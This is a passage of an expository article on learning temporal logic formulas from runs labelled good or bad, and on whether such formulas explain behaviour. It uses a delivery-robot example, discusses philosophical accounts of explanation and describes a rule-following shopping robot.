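# Temporal logic formulas as explanations of good and bad system behaviour

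## Temporal logic and the task of learning a rule from labelled runs

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating rules about how events unfold over time, such as "the robot never drives fast on a wet floor" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Since the late 1970s, engineers have used these languages to specify what a program or machine should do, and software can check a recorded run against the specification. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also built algorithms that take recorded runs that someone has labelled good or bad and search for a formula that is true of the good runs and false of the bad ones.

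Many of these researchers expect the learned formula to be more than a classifier. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, want formulas that distinguish desirable executions of a system from undesirable ones, for example "to explain the root-cause of a bug". Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, describe such formulas as "typically easy to interpret by human users and therefore useful as explanations". These claims are separate, because a formula could be easy to interpret without identifying the cause of a bug, and vice versa. To judge them, one needs to know what a temporal formula can express and exactly what the learning algorithm has to find.

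### From specifying programs to learning from runs

Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, credits temporal logic to Arthur Prior, a philosopher who worried about the conflict between free will and divine foreknowledge. In the 1950s Prior extended propositional logic with operators for "sometime in the future" and "sometime in the past".

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought temporal logic to computing. Pnueli proposed specifying programs by their behaviour over time, because the classical notion of a correct program, one that computes the right output from its input and halts, does not suit an operating system, which ought to run indefinitely. Pnueli argued that the prevailing notions of correctness reduce to two, invariance and eventuality. An invariance is a property that holds at every moment of every execution, for example that two programs never use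 a shared resource at once. An eventuality links one moment to a later one, for example that every request is eventually granted. Pnueli's examples of systems that fit the framework include programs that drive robots.

Model checking followed in the early 1980s, with algorithms that decide whether every possible run of a system satisfies a given formula. According to Vardi, this work had led to an industry-standard language for specifying hardware by 2003.

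In all of this, a person writes the formula and uses it to look for faults in the system. When the formula is the unknown, the task is part of what software engineers call specification mining. Raha and colleagues trace that term to a paper by Ammons and colleagues, who extracted rules from program executions as finite-state machines. Later work aimed to extract temporal logic formulas. Control engineers did similar work with numerical signals, and Raha and colleagues list applications such as using electrocardiograms to tell apart types of cardiac malfunction and detecting lapses of attention in pilots.

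### Runs, propositions and labels

A run (or trace) is a recorded sequence of system states. In the simplest setting, each state is a list of the propositions that are true at that step, and any proposition not listed is false. For example, a delivery robot's runs might be described with two propositions, f for "the robot is driving fast" and w for "the robot is on wet floor". Each pair of square brackets is one step, so in the run [f][f,w][ ][ ] the robot drives fast on dry floor, then fast on wet floor, then slowly on dry floor for two steps.

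- Good: [f][f][ ][ ] and [ ][w][w][ ]
- Bad: [f][f,w][ ][ ] and [ ][f,w][w][ ]

The labels "good" and "bad" may come from a person who watched the robot, from a test, or from a simulator that registers a skid. Each label applies to a whole run. The data doesn't mark the second step of [f][f,w][ ][ ] as where the run went wrong, so a learning algorithm has to work that out, if it can, by comparing runs.

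Labels also cover only recorded runs. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler, one of the inventors of the signal logic described below, remarks that engineers of physical systems never have an explicit division of all possible behaviours into good and bad. They have intuitions about the shape of a response curve or the value of some measurement. So the rule to be learned may not have been written down beforehand, and the labels may be the only thing to check the learned rule against.

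### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators to ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). It originally described infinite runs, but recorded runs are finite. The version for finite runs is called LTLf, and its standard definition comes from a 2013 paper by De Giacomo and Vardi, *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. In a run with steps numbered from 0 to n − 1, a formula is true or false at each step i, as follows.

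| Formula | Reading for the robot | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| G p ("always") | G ¬w: the robot is never on wet floor | p is true at every step from i to n − 1 |
| F p ("eventually") | F w: the robot is on wet floor at some point | p is true at one or more steps from i to n − 1 |
| X p ("next") | X f: the robot drives fast at the next step | i is less than n − 1, and p is true at step i + 1 |
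| p U q ("until") | f U w: the robot drives fast until it is on wet floor, and it does get there | q is true at some step j from i to n − 1, and p is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0, so the formula f means only that the robot drives fast at step 0. The run [f][f,w][ ][ ] satisfies F w, X f and f U w, but not G f, since the robot is no longer driving fast at step 2. The run [f][f][ ][ ] does not satisfy f U w, because no step has a wet floor.

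The present counts as part of the future, so if w is true now, F w is also true now. So is f U w, even if the robot has not driven fast at all. The logic needs only two temporal operators, X and U, since F p abbreviates "true U p" and G p abbreviates ¬F¬p, which means that there is no step at which p fails.

Under the clause for X, X p is false at the last step of a run whatever p is, because there is no next step. Even X true is false there, so ¬X true holds only at the last step and can be used to pick it out. For the same reason, ¬X w and X ¬w are not equivalent. At the last step, ¬X w ("it is not the case that the next step is wet") is true, but X ¬w ("the next step is dry") is false.

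How X is defined at the last step can determine whether a run satisfies a rule. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) give the rule G(low → X charge) for a delivery agent, which means that whenever the battery is low, the agent must charge at the next step. If the battery is low at the last step, the run violates the rule because there is no next step, and changing anything else in the run won't fix this. A reader may well feel that the agent did nothing wrong and the recording stopped too early. A second operator, weak next, handles such cases by being true at the last step, so the same run satisfies the rule if weak next replaces X. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for these logics in the proof language Lean, includes both operators. To interpret a learned formula that contains X, a reader has to know which of the two the algorithm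 used.

Some formulas lose their usual meaning on finite runs. Over infinite runs, GF p means that p happens infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite run it means only that p is true at the last step. F p holds at every step if p is true at the last one, and fails at the last step if p is false there. FG p, "from some point on, always p", reduces to the same condition. But G(request → F grant), which nests F inside G through a conditional, keeps its meaning and is as useful on finite runs as on infinite ones.

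LTLf also cannot express some rules, such as "the run has an even number of steps". A limit that matters more for explanation is that, as De Giacomo and Vardi note, a linear logic like this describes the runs that actually happen, not those that are possible. For example, it can express that the robot braked only when its brakes worked, but not that the robot could have braked and did not.

### Thresholds and time intervals

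In the robot runs, someone had to decide what speed counts as fast before recording any f. In signal temporal logic (STL), the formula specifies that speed. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* for quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, as in speed > 1.2, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. G[a,b] p is true at time t if p holds throughout the period from t + a to t + b, and F[a,b] p is true at time t if p holds at some moment in that period.

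A later paper by the same authors, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, has a typical specification. A signal x must always stay between −6 and 6. In addition, whenever a trigger switches on, x must within 600 time units enter the band between −1 and 1 and remain there for at least 300. In symbols, with "rise" for the moment when the trigger switches on:

G( |x| < 6 ∧ (rise → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1) )

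The inner part, F followed by G, expresses "settles down", meaning that from some moment in the first interval, the calm lasts for the whole of the second. The formula's meaning depends heavily on its four numbers, and an algorithm that learns STL formulas has to find such numbers as well as the arrangement of operators.

### Robustness

An STL formula can also return a number in place of a plain yes or no. The number, called robustness, gives the margin by which a signal satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, set out the usual rules:

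- for a threshold, s > c, the robustness at a given time is s − c;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" the maximum;
- "always" takes the minimum over its time interval;
- "eventually" takes the maximum over its time interval.

Their example is a signal with five values, here with the margin over the threshold 1 in the bottom row.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
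|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| s − 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The robustness of F[1,4](s > 1), "at some time from 1 to 4 the signal exceeds 1", is the largest margin in columns 1 to 4. That is 0.1, so the signal barely satisfies the formula. The robustness of G[1,4](s > 1) is the smallest margin in those columns, −2, so the signal clearly violates that formula. The conjunction of the first formula with G[0,3](s > −0.5) has the smaller of their two robustness values. The margins over −0.5 at times 0 to 3 are 2.5, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.5, so G[0,3](s > −0.5) has robustness 0.5 and the conjunction has robustness 0.1.

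Any signal that differs from this one by less than the size of its robustness, here 0.1, at every moment gets the same verdict. If the value at time 1 falls from 1.1 to 1.0, the robustness of F[1,4](s > 1) drops to zero, which Li and colleagues count as a violation. That is right for a strict threshold, but a signal that only just reaches 1 would satisfy F[1,4](s ≥ 1) and still have robustness zero. How to treat zero is a matter of convention, but the choice can matter in practice because a learned threshold can easily fall exactly on a data point.

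Robustness is a rather crude measure of how well a run went. Maler observes that it depends on the worst value in the signal, so a robot that exceeds its speed limit for an instant gets the same score as one that exceeds it by the same amount all afternoon. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, point out that only the sign matters for classification and that the magnitude depends on the units of measurement, so switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by a hundred. If a formula joins a speed limit to a temperature limit, the minimum compares metres per second with degrees, and the choice of units affects which condition looks closer to failing.

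### The learning problem

The input to the learning problem is a set of good runs and a set of bad runs. The output is a separating formula, which every good run satisfies and every bad run violates. Neider and Gavran stress that requiring the formula to classify every example correctly differs from ordinary machine learning, where one tolerates some mistakes on the training examples in the hope of doing well on new ones.

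In this form, the problem always has a solution, provided that no run carries both labels. Neider and Gavran sketch a method that compares each good run with each bad run, finds the first step at which they differ, and writes a small formula describing the difference. For example, the good run [f][f][ ][ ] and the bad run [f][f,w][ ][ ] first differ at step 1, where only the bad one has w, so X ¬w is true only of the good run. The method joins the formulas for each good run with "and", then joins the results with "or". The final formula separates the runs perfectly but is close to worthless, because it is little more than a list of differences between particular runs.

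The task is therefore interesting because the formula must be small. Size is usually measured by the number of subformulas. For example, G¬(f∧w) has size five because its subformulas are f, w, f∧w, ¬(f∧w) and G¬(f∧w). Neider and Gavran want a small formula because people generally find short formulas easier to understand. They do not argue that the shortest formula is the most likely to be true of the system, and they acknowledge that several formulas of minimal size, with different meanings, may fit the same runs.

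An example from Raha and colleagues shows how much the learned formula depends on the sample of runs, even when the robot stays the same. A robot empties office wastebins into a container. In one good run, it passes through the office and then reaches the container; in one bad run, it visits them in the opposite order. The formula F(o ∧ FX c), "at some point the robot is in the office, and at some later point at the container", separates the two. Two more bad runs are then added, in which the robot visits the office and the container in the right order but crosses a wet area. The old formula is true of both, so it no longer separates good from bad. A possible replacement is F(o ∧ FX c) ∧ G¬w, which also forbids the wet area.

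For the delivery robot a natural candidate is

A = G¬(f∧w)

or in English: at no step does the robot drive fast on wet floor. To check it by hand, go through each run and look for a step with both f and w.

| Run | Label | Steps with both f and w | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| [f][f][ ][ ] | good | none | true |
| [ ][w][w][ ] | good | none | true |
| [f][f,w][ ][ ] | bad | step 1 | false |
| [ ][f,w][w][ ] | bad | step 1 | false |

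So A separates the runs. It is an invariance in Pnueli's sense, and it has the same form as a classic specification that Vardi writes as "always not (CS1 and CS2)" in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*. That specification means that two programs are never in their critical sections, the parts that use a shared resource, at the same time. The four runs suit this kind of rule unusually well because each bad run is a copy of a good one with a single proposition added at step 1, w in one case and f in the other. Good and bad runs seldom match this closely in real recordings.

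They are also noisy. A tired observer mislabels a run, or the outcome depends on something nobody recorded, such as the weight of the parcel, and two identical runs end up with opposite labels. In that case no formula can separate them. Even where one can, Raha and colleagues warn, insisting on a perfect fit tends to produce a formula that accommodates the errors. The usual remedy is to allow some mistakes and count them with the misclassification rate:

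misclassification rate = (good runs that violate the formula + bad runs that satisfy it) ÷ (number of runs)

Raha and colleagues look for a small formula whose rate stays below a set tolerance. In both their STL papers, Li and colleagues look for a formula with the lowest possible rate.

On the robot runs, A has a misclassification rate of 0. The simpler rule G¬w, "never on wet floor", wrongly rejects the good run [ ][w][w][ ] and gets the other three right, so its rate is 1/4. G¬f, "never fast", also has a rate of 1/4, because it misclassifies only [f][f][ ][ ]. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many runs of each kind there are. If 95 out of 100 recorded runs are good, a formula that is true of every run has a misclassification rate of only 5 per cent, yet it gives no information about what makes a run bad.

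## Different questions behind "why is this behaviour bad?"

Formula A, "the robot never drives fast on wet floor", classifies all four robot runs correctly, so it seems a natural answer to someone who asks why the robot's behaviour in [f][f,w][ ][ ] was bad. Whether it satisfies them depends on which of at least four things they meant by the question.

| Question | A possible answer for the robot |
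|---|---|
| What distinguishes the runs labelled bad from the runs labelled good? | Every bad run has a step at which the robot drives fast on wet floor, and no good run has one. |
| Which events made this run break the rule? | At step 1 the robot was driving fast and the floor was wet. |
| What made the robot behave this way? | Its moisture sensor is slow, so the speed controller did not yet have the reading. |
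| Why does such behaviour deserve to be called bad? | A robot that drives fast on wet floor may skid into someone. |

A fully answers only the question of what distinguishes the two groups. To find the events that broke the rule, one has to check A against the run, which is quick for A but can be hard for a formula that nests several operators. The slow sensor and the danger of skidding don't appear in A.

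A learned formula can't show what caused the behaviour or why the observer objects to it, because the learning algorithm's output depends only on the labelled runs and its own settings. A second robot with a working sensor could produce the same four runs if its programmers forgot to make its speed depend on the floor, and the algorithm would return the same formula. An observer who didn't mind skidding but objected to fast wheels spraying dirty water on the walls would give the same labels, so the formula would again be the same. To decide between these explanations, someone has to look beyond the runs, for example at the robot's code or the observer's instructions.

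A request for a cause is ambiguous because it can mean either what made the robot drive fast on wet floor or whether driving fast on wet floor made the run go wrong. If a simulator labels a run bad whenever the robot skids, a formula describing fast driving on wet floor may identify a cause of the skid without explaining why the robot drove that way.

### What authors of learning papers mean by "explain"

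*Learning Linear Temporal Properties for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Ghiorzi, Colledanchise and colleagues, 2023) makes the most ambitious claims. Its abstract describes the task as finding "the best explanation for how two sets of execution traces differ", which is the question of what distinguishes good runs from bad. In the introduction, the formula "encodes the reason why" some runs succeed and others don't. Later, in the problem definition, a separating formula is "an explanation of what causes some traces in the sample to be positive". Throughout, the formula only has to separate the two sets of runs, a requirement that doesn't involve causes.

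Ghiorzi and colleagues try to close the gap with Occam's razor, which they take to mean that the shortest explanation is the most likely to be correct and to extend to new examples. But a formula's length depends on which propositions someone chose to record. If the robot's log had a single proposition z for "driving fast on wet floor", A could be written as G¬z, which would reduce its size from five to three without making it any more likely to be true. Preferring short formulas is a sensible way to avoid ones that merely list the data, but shortness is weak evidence about causes.

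In their test case, a robot has to grasp a token and carry it to a destination before its battery runs out, and it can visit a charging station on the way. If the algorithm returned a formula meaning that the battery never runs out before delivery, an engineer would still want to know whether the failing robot ignored the charger, took a long route or had an old battery.

Neider and Gavran, who hope to explain the root cause of a bug, note that their algorithm can return further formulas for the same runs, which "allows generating multiple explanations for the observed data". For the delivery robot, one alternative is X¬(f∧w), which means that the robot is not driving fast on wet floor at step 1. This formula is the same size as A and separates the four runs just as well. Both formulas describe the four runs correctly, but they give different results for a run in which the robot drives fast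 on wet floor at step 3, so at most one of them can be the rule the observer was applying. Neider and Gavran express no preference among formulas of minimal size and leave the matter to future work.

Camacho and McIlraith (2019) are more modest in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*. They want "a high-level description of the behavior observed" in the good runs that excludes the bad ones, and they prefer small formulas because simpler models tend to generalise better. They state as a premise that LTL is easier to interpret than other formal languages. When they speak of explaining, they mean explaining "why a particular classification was made" when a program recognises which plan an agent is following. If the program classifies by checking a formula, citing the formula explains why the program classified the run as bad, which is a different question from why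 the run was bad.

### Derivation from laws

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what separates an explanation from a description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the recent discussion begins with the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "involving laws"), whose most influential statement is Carl Hempel's.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start from the difference between asking "why?" and asking only "what?". One of their examples is a mercury thermometer that someone dips into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises. The explanation is that the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, and that the mercury then warms and expands more than the glass did. Here, general laws about heat and expansion, together with facts about this thermometer,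 logically imply the drop and the rise. From such cases they extract four conditions:

- the description of what happened must follow logically from the explanation;
- the explanation must contain general laws, and the derivation must need them;
- the explanation must be testable by experiment or observation;
- the explanation must be true.

We can use A to make the following argument about the bad run. Every run in which the robot drives fast on wet floor at some step is bad. In this run, the robot does so at step 1. Therefore, this run is bad. The argument is valid, but it would not be without the general premise. It is also testable, since a single good run with fast driving on wet floor would refute that premise.

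It is harder to establish that A is true, because A fits four runs but the fifth may refute it. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that an explanation be strongly supported by evidence, not that it be true, but they rejected the idea. On their view, if a later run refutes A, then A never explained the earlier runs, even if the evidence at the time supported it strongly.

The general premise also has to be a law, and a general statement can be true without being one. If a basket contains only red apples, "Every apple in this basket is red" is true, but nobody would cite it to explain the colour of one apple. "All sixteen ice cubes in this freezing tray are colder than 10 degrees" also covers only a few objects, yet Hempel and Oppenheim are willing to treat it as lawlike because it follows from more general laws.

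As a statement about four recorded runs, A is like the apples example. It becomes like the ice cubes example if something more general supports it. The algorithm returns the same formula whether "bad" means "skidded" or "the observer didn't like it". If it means "skidded", A follows at least roughly from physics that applies to other robots and floors, because water reduces the grip of wheels and a fast robot needs more grip to turn or stop. If it means "the observer didn't like it", no such support is apparent.

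### Derivations that don't explain

Two well-known kinds of counterexample show that a derivation can meet all these conditions and still explain nothing. In one, the derivation runs in the wrong direction. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow's length. But one can equally derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, and that doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The philosopher Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) gives an astronomical example, in which the speed of a receding star explains the red shift in its light, but the red shift doesn't explain the speed. Lipton's diagnosis is that causes explain their effects and not the other way round.

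Learned formulas can easily be flagpole cases. Suppose the robot calls for help after it skids, and the log records these calls as h. The bad runs become [f][f,w][ ][h] and [ ][f,w][w][h], while the good runs contain no h. The formula G¬h, "the robot never calls for help", then separates the good runs from the bad ones perfectly. It has size three and A has size five, so an algorithm that looks for the smallest formula will not choose A. We can correctly infer from the call that the run was bad, but the call is a consequence of the trouble. A formula that refers to steps and times can look like a causal story, but nothing in the learning problem forces the algorithm to prefer earlier events to later ones.

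The other kind of counterexample involves irrelevant premises. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) describes a man, John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, so Jones avoids pregnancy. The premises are true, the derivation is valid and the generalisation is essential to it, but the pills have nothing to do with the result. In a similar example that Salmon credits to Henry Kyburg, a sample of salt is said to dissolve in water because someone cast a dissolving spell on it and all salt under such a spell dissolves.

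Salmon proposes, as a first approximation, that the facts in an explanation must make the outcome substantially more probable than it was without them. A does well by this standard. Half of the four runs are bad, compared with two out of three runs with some fast driving and two out of three with some wet floor. Every run in which the two coincide is bad. Each part of A therefore raises the probability of a bad run, and the combination raises it more than either part alone.

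Preferring small formulas helps remove irrelevant parts. Suppose p means that the robot's power light is on, and p is true at every step. Then G¬(f∧w∧p) also separates the runs, but p is as irrelevant as Jones's pills. An algorithm that minimises size will drop p, because the shorter formula separates the runs equally well. There are also formal tests for irrelevant parts of a formula. But neither minimal size nor Salmon's rough standard excludes G¬h, because the formula has no irrelevant part to remove and a call for help raises the probability that the run was bad from one half to certainty.

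### Why this rather than that

The learning problem looks better suited to another account of explanation. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that people often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that the alternative they have in mind determines which causes explain it. An Indian peasant may attribute a famine to drought, while a World Health Organization official attributes it to the government's failure to stock enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India had one when other countries with a drought did not.

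According to Lipton, explaining such a contrast requires a cause that made the difference, usually one that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, if Jones did not have syphilis. Lipton notes that this closely resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't. A separating formula comes from the same kind of comparison.

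In the four robot runs, the explanation for a bad run depends on which good run it is compared with. If someone asks why [f][f,w][ ][ ] was bad when its twin [f][f][ ][ ] was good, the natural answer is the wet floor. If they ask the same about [ ][f,w][w][ ] and its twin [ ][w][w][ ], the natural answer is the speed. A forbids the combination of speed and a wet floor, so it summarises both contrasts but doesn't show which one matters for a given run.

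Whoever assembles the runs also chooses which contrast the formula explains, perhaps without thinking about it. Someone may want to know why the robot drove fast rather than slowly on the wet floor, why it took the wet corridor rather than the dry one, or why it behaved this way when an identical robot next door did not. Answering the last question with a learned formula would require runs of both robots, labelled by robot, because four good and bad runs of a single robot contain no information about how the two differ.

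An example from Lipton supports the use of separating formulas. Suppose the owner of a car that is belching black smoke is given a complete derivation of the smoke from laws of nature and facts about the engine. This may be little help, because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of those could stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A separating formula starts from the right comparison because it leaves out whatever good and bad runs share. For example, a sensible formula for skids won't mention the wheel motor, which is necessary for every skid but is also present in good runs.

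Still, Lipton asks for a cause that made the difference, while an algorithm finds a difference that need not be a cause, such as the call for help that is present in both bad runs and absent from both good ones. Lipton also admits that real cases seldom have only one causal difference, and that the account needs some way to handle several. Real recordings of robots will usually differ in dozens of ways, and a small formula describes only one or two of them.

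### What would change under intervention

Woodward (2000) argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that a causal explanation must show how the outcome would change if an intervention changed the factors said to explain it. In his example of a drug trial, the experimenters intervene by giving the drug to some patients and withholding it from others. The trial can't show whether the drug works if the treated patients were healthier to begin with, or if knowing that they are getting treatment makes them recover. So an intervention on X, meant to test its effect on Y, must affect Y only through X and must not be correlated with other causes of Y.

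A barometer is the standard example of something that predicts an event without explaining it. Falling air pressure both lowers the barometer reading and brings a storm. Woodward imagines someone who sets the dial using a random number generator and nails it in place. One would expect storms to come and go as before, and the correlation between dial and storm to disappear.

The same method settles whether G¬h explains the skids. An engineer could disable the help call in runs chosen by coin toss. The robot would skid as often as before, so the call doesn't explain the skids. But if the observer labels the runs by listening for the call, disabling it would turn bad labels into good ones. The call would then be a cause of the label without being a cause of any trouble. When a person labels the runs, the labels and what went wrong can have completely different explanations.

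Whether A passes the test depends on why runs are labelled bad. If the label records a skid, capping the robot's speed on wet floor should remove most of the bad labels, and so should drying the floor. But suppose the cleaners mop at noon, when the corridor is full of visitors, and the observer marks a run bad whenever the robot rushes past people. Capping the speed would still help, but drying the floor would not, because the wet floor only coincided with the visitors. A would then be right about the speed and wrong about the floor. The recorded runs are the same in both cases, so telling which is true requires an intervention or knowledge of the corridor.

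Woodward is less strict than Hempel and Oppenheim in one respect, because he doesn't require a generalisation to be a law in order to explain. It can have exceptions and hold only within limits, as long as it continues to hold under interventions within those limits. A rule that works for one robot, with one set of tyres, in one building could qualify. This suits learned formulas, which are rarely plausible as laws of nature. But they lack evidence from interventions, since passively recorded runs contain none.

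### Is a good summary already an explanation?

An engineer might reasonably think that the philosophers are asking too much. Suppose there are four hundred runs, half of them bad, and nobody knows what the bad ones have in common. The algorithm then returns A, a single rule that implies all the labels and lets the engineer predict new ones. It would be odd to say that replacing four hundred separate facts with one such rule explains nothing.

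Some of the same philosophers can be cited in support. Hempel and Oppenheim hold that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and that explanation matters because of its predictive power. They also accept that a regularity can explain its instances before anyone has explained the regularity. The law of refraction explains why an oar looks bent in water, and the wave theory of light explains the law of refraction, but the first explanation was good without the second. Likewise, A might explain why one run was bad even if nobody knows why A holds. Woodward gives an account only of causal explanation and leaves open whether there are other kinds.

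This defence works when we want to explain the labelling. Suppose an engineer inherits an undocumented automatic test that fails runs in which the robot drives fast on wet floor. Then "because the robot drove fast on wet floor" fully explains why those runs failed, and an engineer who learns A has discovered what the test does. A's fit to the four runs doesn't prove this, since X¬(f∧w) fits them too, but it makes A a reasonable hypothesis to check against further runs.

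The defence doesn't apply to the robot's behaviour. According to *Contrastive Explanation*, understanding why something happens is just knowing more than that it happens, namely knowing its causal history. Everyone who looks at the moon regularly can know that the same side always faces the earth, but most of them have no idea why. Similarly, someone who has A knows that the robot's bad runs are those with fast driving on wet floor, but may know nothing about the slow sensor. Knowing A can still be hard-won and valuable, and it helps the engineer see where to look for a cause.

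### What makes behaviour bad

These accounts all explain why things happen, but not why driving fast on a wet floor is bad. One could trace a skid in full detail, from the slow sensor to the dent in the wall, without finding a reason to disapprove of it. Disapproval requires a standard, such as that robots ought not to endanger people.

Given a standard, we can separate the features that make conduct bad from those that merely accompany it. The robot calls for help in every bad run, but that call is probably the only thing it did right. If someone mistook G¬h for a norm and trained the robot to satisfy it, the robot would still skid but would no longer call for help.

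The cause of a bad behaviour also differs from the feature that makes it bad. The slow sensor causes the fast driving on wet floor, but it isn't what is bad about it, since a robot with a slow sensor that always drives slowly harms nobody. The feature in A, driving fast on wet floor, may itself be only a proxy for what matters. On an empty, fenced test track, it could be harmless or even the purpose of the test. If the objection is the risk to people, A is a convenient rule for places where people walk, and someone has to know about that risk to see where the rule stops applying.

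If the standard used to label behaviour is wrong, fitting a formula to the labels won't correct it. A manager who cares only about delivery times might label every cautious run bad. The algorithm would then return a rule against caution, possibly with a misclassification rate of 0. That rate measures how well the rule matches the manager's labels, not whether those labels are right.

Mistakes get in the same way. Suppose the observer wrongly marks the good run [ ][w][w][ ] as bad. The only good run left is [f][f][ ][ ], and all three bad runs contain wet floor. Now G¬w, "never on wet floor", which used to have a misclassification rate of 1/4, separates the runs perfectly. It is also smaller than A, so an algorithm that minimises size will choose it. One wrong label has turned a rule about speed on wet floors into a ban on wet floors. The best safeguard is probably to show the formula to the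 observer, who may notice that it forbids slow driving on a wet floor, which nobody intended.

### When the formula is the norm

Citing a rule does justify a verdict if the rule already has authority. Suppose the building's management has decided that robots must not drive fast on wet floors, and "bad" means "in breach of the building's rules". Then citing A justifies the verdict on a run, much as citing the offside rule justifies a referee's decision to disallow a goal. An algorithm might rediscover A from the labels, but A's authority comes from the management's decision. X¬(f∧w) fits the same four runs but doesn't justify the verdicts, because nobody adopted it as a rule.

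This kind of justification is not an explanation in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense. They require the laws in an explanation of an empirical fact to have factual content when taken together, but the general premise here, that runs with fast driving on wet floor are bad, is now true by definition. A justification, such as a referee's, needs a rule that is in force and a fact that falls under it, but not an empirical law.

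An agent can go further and use such rules to decide what to do. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, built one that answers questions about its conduct by citing the temporal logic rules it follows. In their test scenario, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, and it can afford only one of them. It has two rules, which in simplified form are:

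- G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)): never leave the store holding an object o that you have not bought;
- F(leave ∧ holding(o)): leave the store holding o, for as many objects o as possible.

The robot counts the objects for which it breaks each rule and chooses the plan with the lowest weighted total. It can trade off rules of equal priority by weight, but no amount of success with a lower-priority rule makes up for breaking a higher-priority one. The rule against shoplifting has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

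When someone asks why the robot made some statement true, the program first checks whether the statement is true, and then whether it could have been false. If it could, the program constructs an alternative run in which the statement is false and compares the two runs against the rules. For example, if a person asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the program replies that the robot could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. If the person asks for details, the program describes a run in which the robot picks up both items, pays only for the watch and leaves with the unpaid glasses.

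The shoplifting rule has the same form as A, since both require that a certain combination never occur. But it plays a different role, because the robot computed its plan from the rule. If someone deleted the rule, the robot would leave with both items. The rule therefore passes Woodward's test as an explanation of what the robot did, and to anyone who accepts that robots shouldn't steal, it also justifies that behaviour. Kasenberg and colleagues make the same distinction, contrasting their interest in "justifying the agent's choice of plan" with earlier work that uses temporal logic to "succinctly describe the difference between two plans".

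Readable rules don't explain behaviour on their own. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, observe that people had promoted temporal logic as a language for interpretable objectives but had paid little attention to explaining the behaviour of agents with such objectives. When several rules apply, a person who reads them all may still not see why the robot left the watch behind, because that depends on the prices, the budget and the priorities.

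The shopping robot's answers are also reliable only because of how its designers built it. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that every action has a predictable result and that the agent has found and carried out the best plan under its rules. Their program doesn't consider that the alternative run might have been better. If a different mechanism had chosen the actions and someone had fitted the rules to its behaviour afterwards, the same answers could be false.

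The robot's justification ends at its priorities. If a person asks how leaving with the unpaid glasses would have been worse, the robot replies that it is worse than not leaving with the watch. This accurately reports the ranking its designers gave it. The person would have to ask the designers why theft should rank as worse than disappointing the customer.

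## Methods that learn a separating formula

The designers of the shopping robot wrote its rules themselves. When nobody has written the rule down, an algorithm has to search for it among infinitely many formulas. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers searched in at least five ways: by solving a logic puzzle, building a tree of simple tests, listing formulas from short to long, training a neural network, and taking a random walk guided by probabilities. Every method has to limit the formulas it considers and rank those that fit the runs. Researchers try to make the result interpretable mostly through these limits and rankings.

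### Raising the size until a formula fits

Neider and Gavran fix a size n and ask whether any formula with n subformulas separates the runs. They translate this question into propositional logic, which has no temporal operators, and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make many logical conditions true together. If no formula of size n works, the algorithm raises n by one and tries again, so the first formula it finds is as small as possible.

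The translation treats the unknown formula as n numbered nodes. Each node holds a proposition or an operator, and an operator applies only to nodes with lower numbers. The last node stands for the whole formula. The solver chooses what each node holds, which nodes it applies to, and whether it is true at each step of each run. Conditions keep these choices consistent. For example, a node that holds "and" must be true at exactly those steps where both of the nodes it applies to are true. The last node must also be true at step 0 of every good run and false at step 0 of every bad run.

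Neider and Gavran wrote their conditions for infinite runs that end in a repeating loop, but they note that finite runs are also easy to handle. Camacho and McIlraith built a SAT-based method for finite runs in 2019.

Among the four robot runs, the good run [f][f][ ][ ] and the bad run [f][f,w][ ][ ] have f at the same steps, so no formula that mentions only f can tell them apart. The other two runs have w at the same steps, which rules out formulas that mention only w. A separating formula must contain f, w and an operator that joins them, so the search finds nothing at sizes one and two. All the candidates of size three fail too. For example, f U w is false of the good run [f][f][ ][ ] because its floor is never wet.

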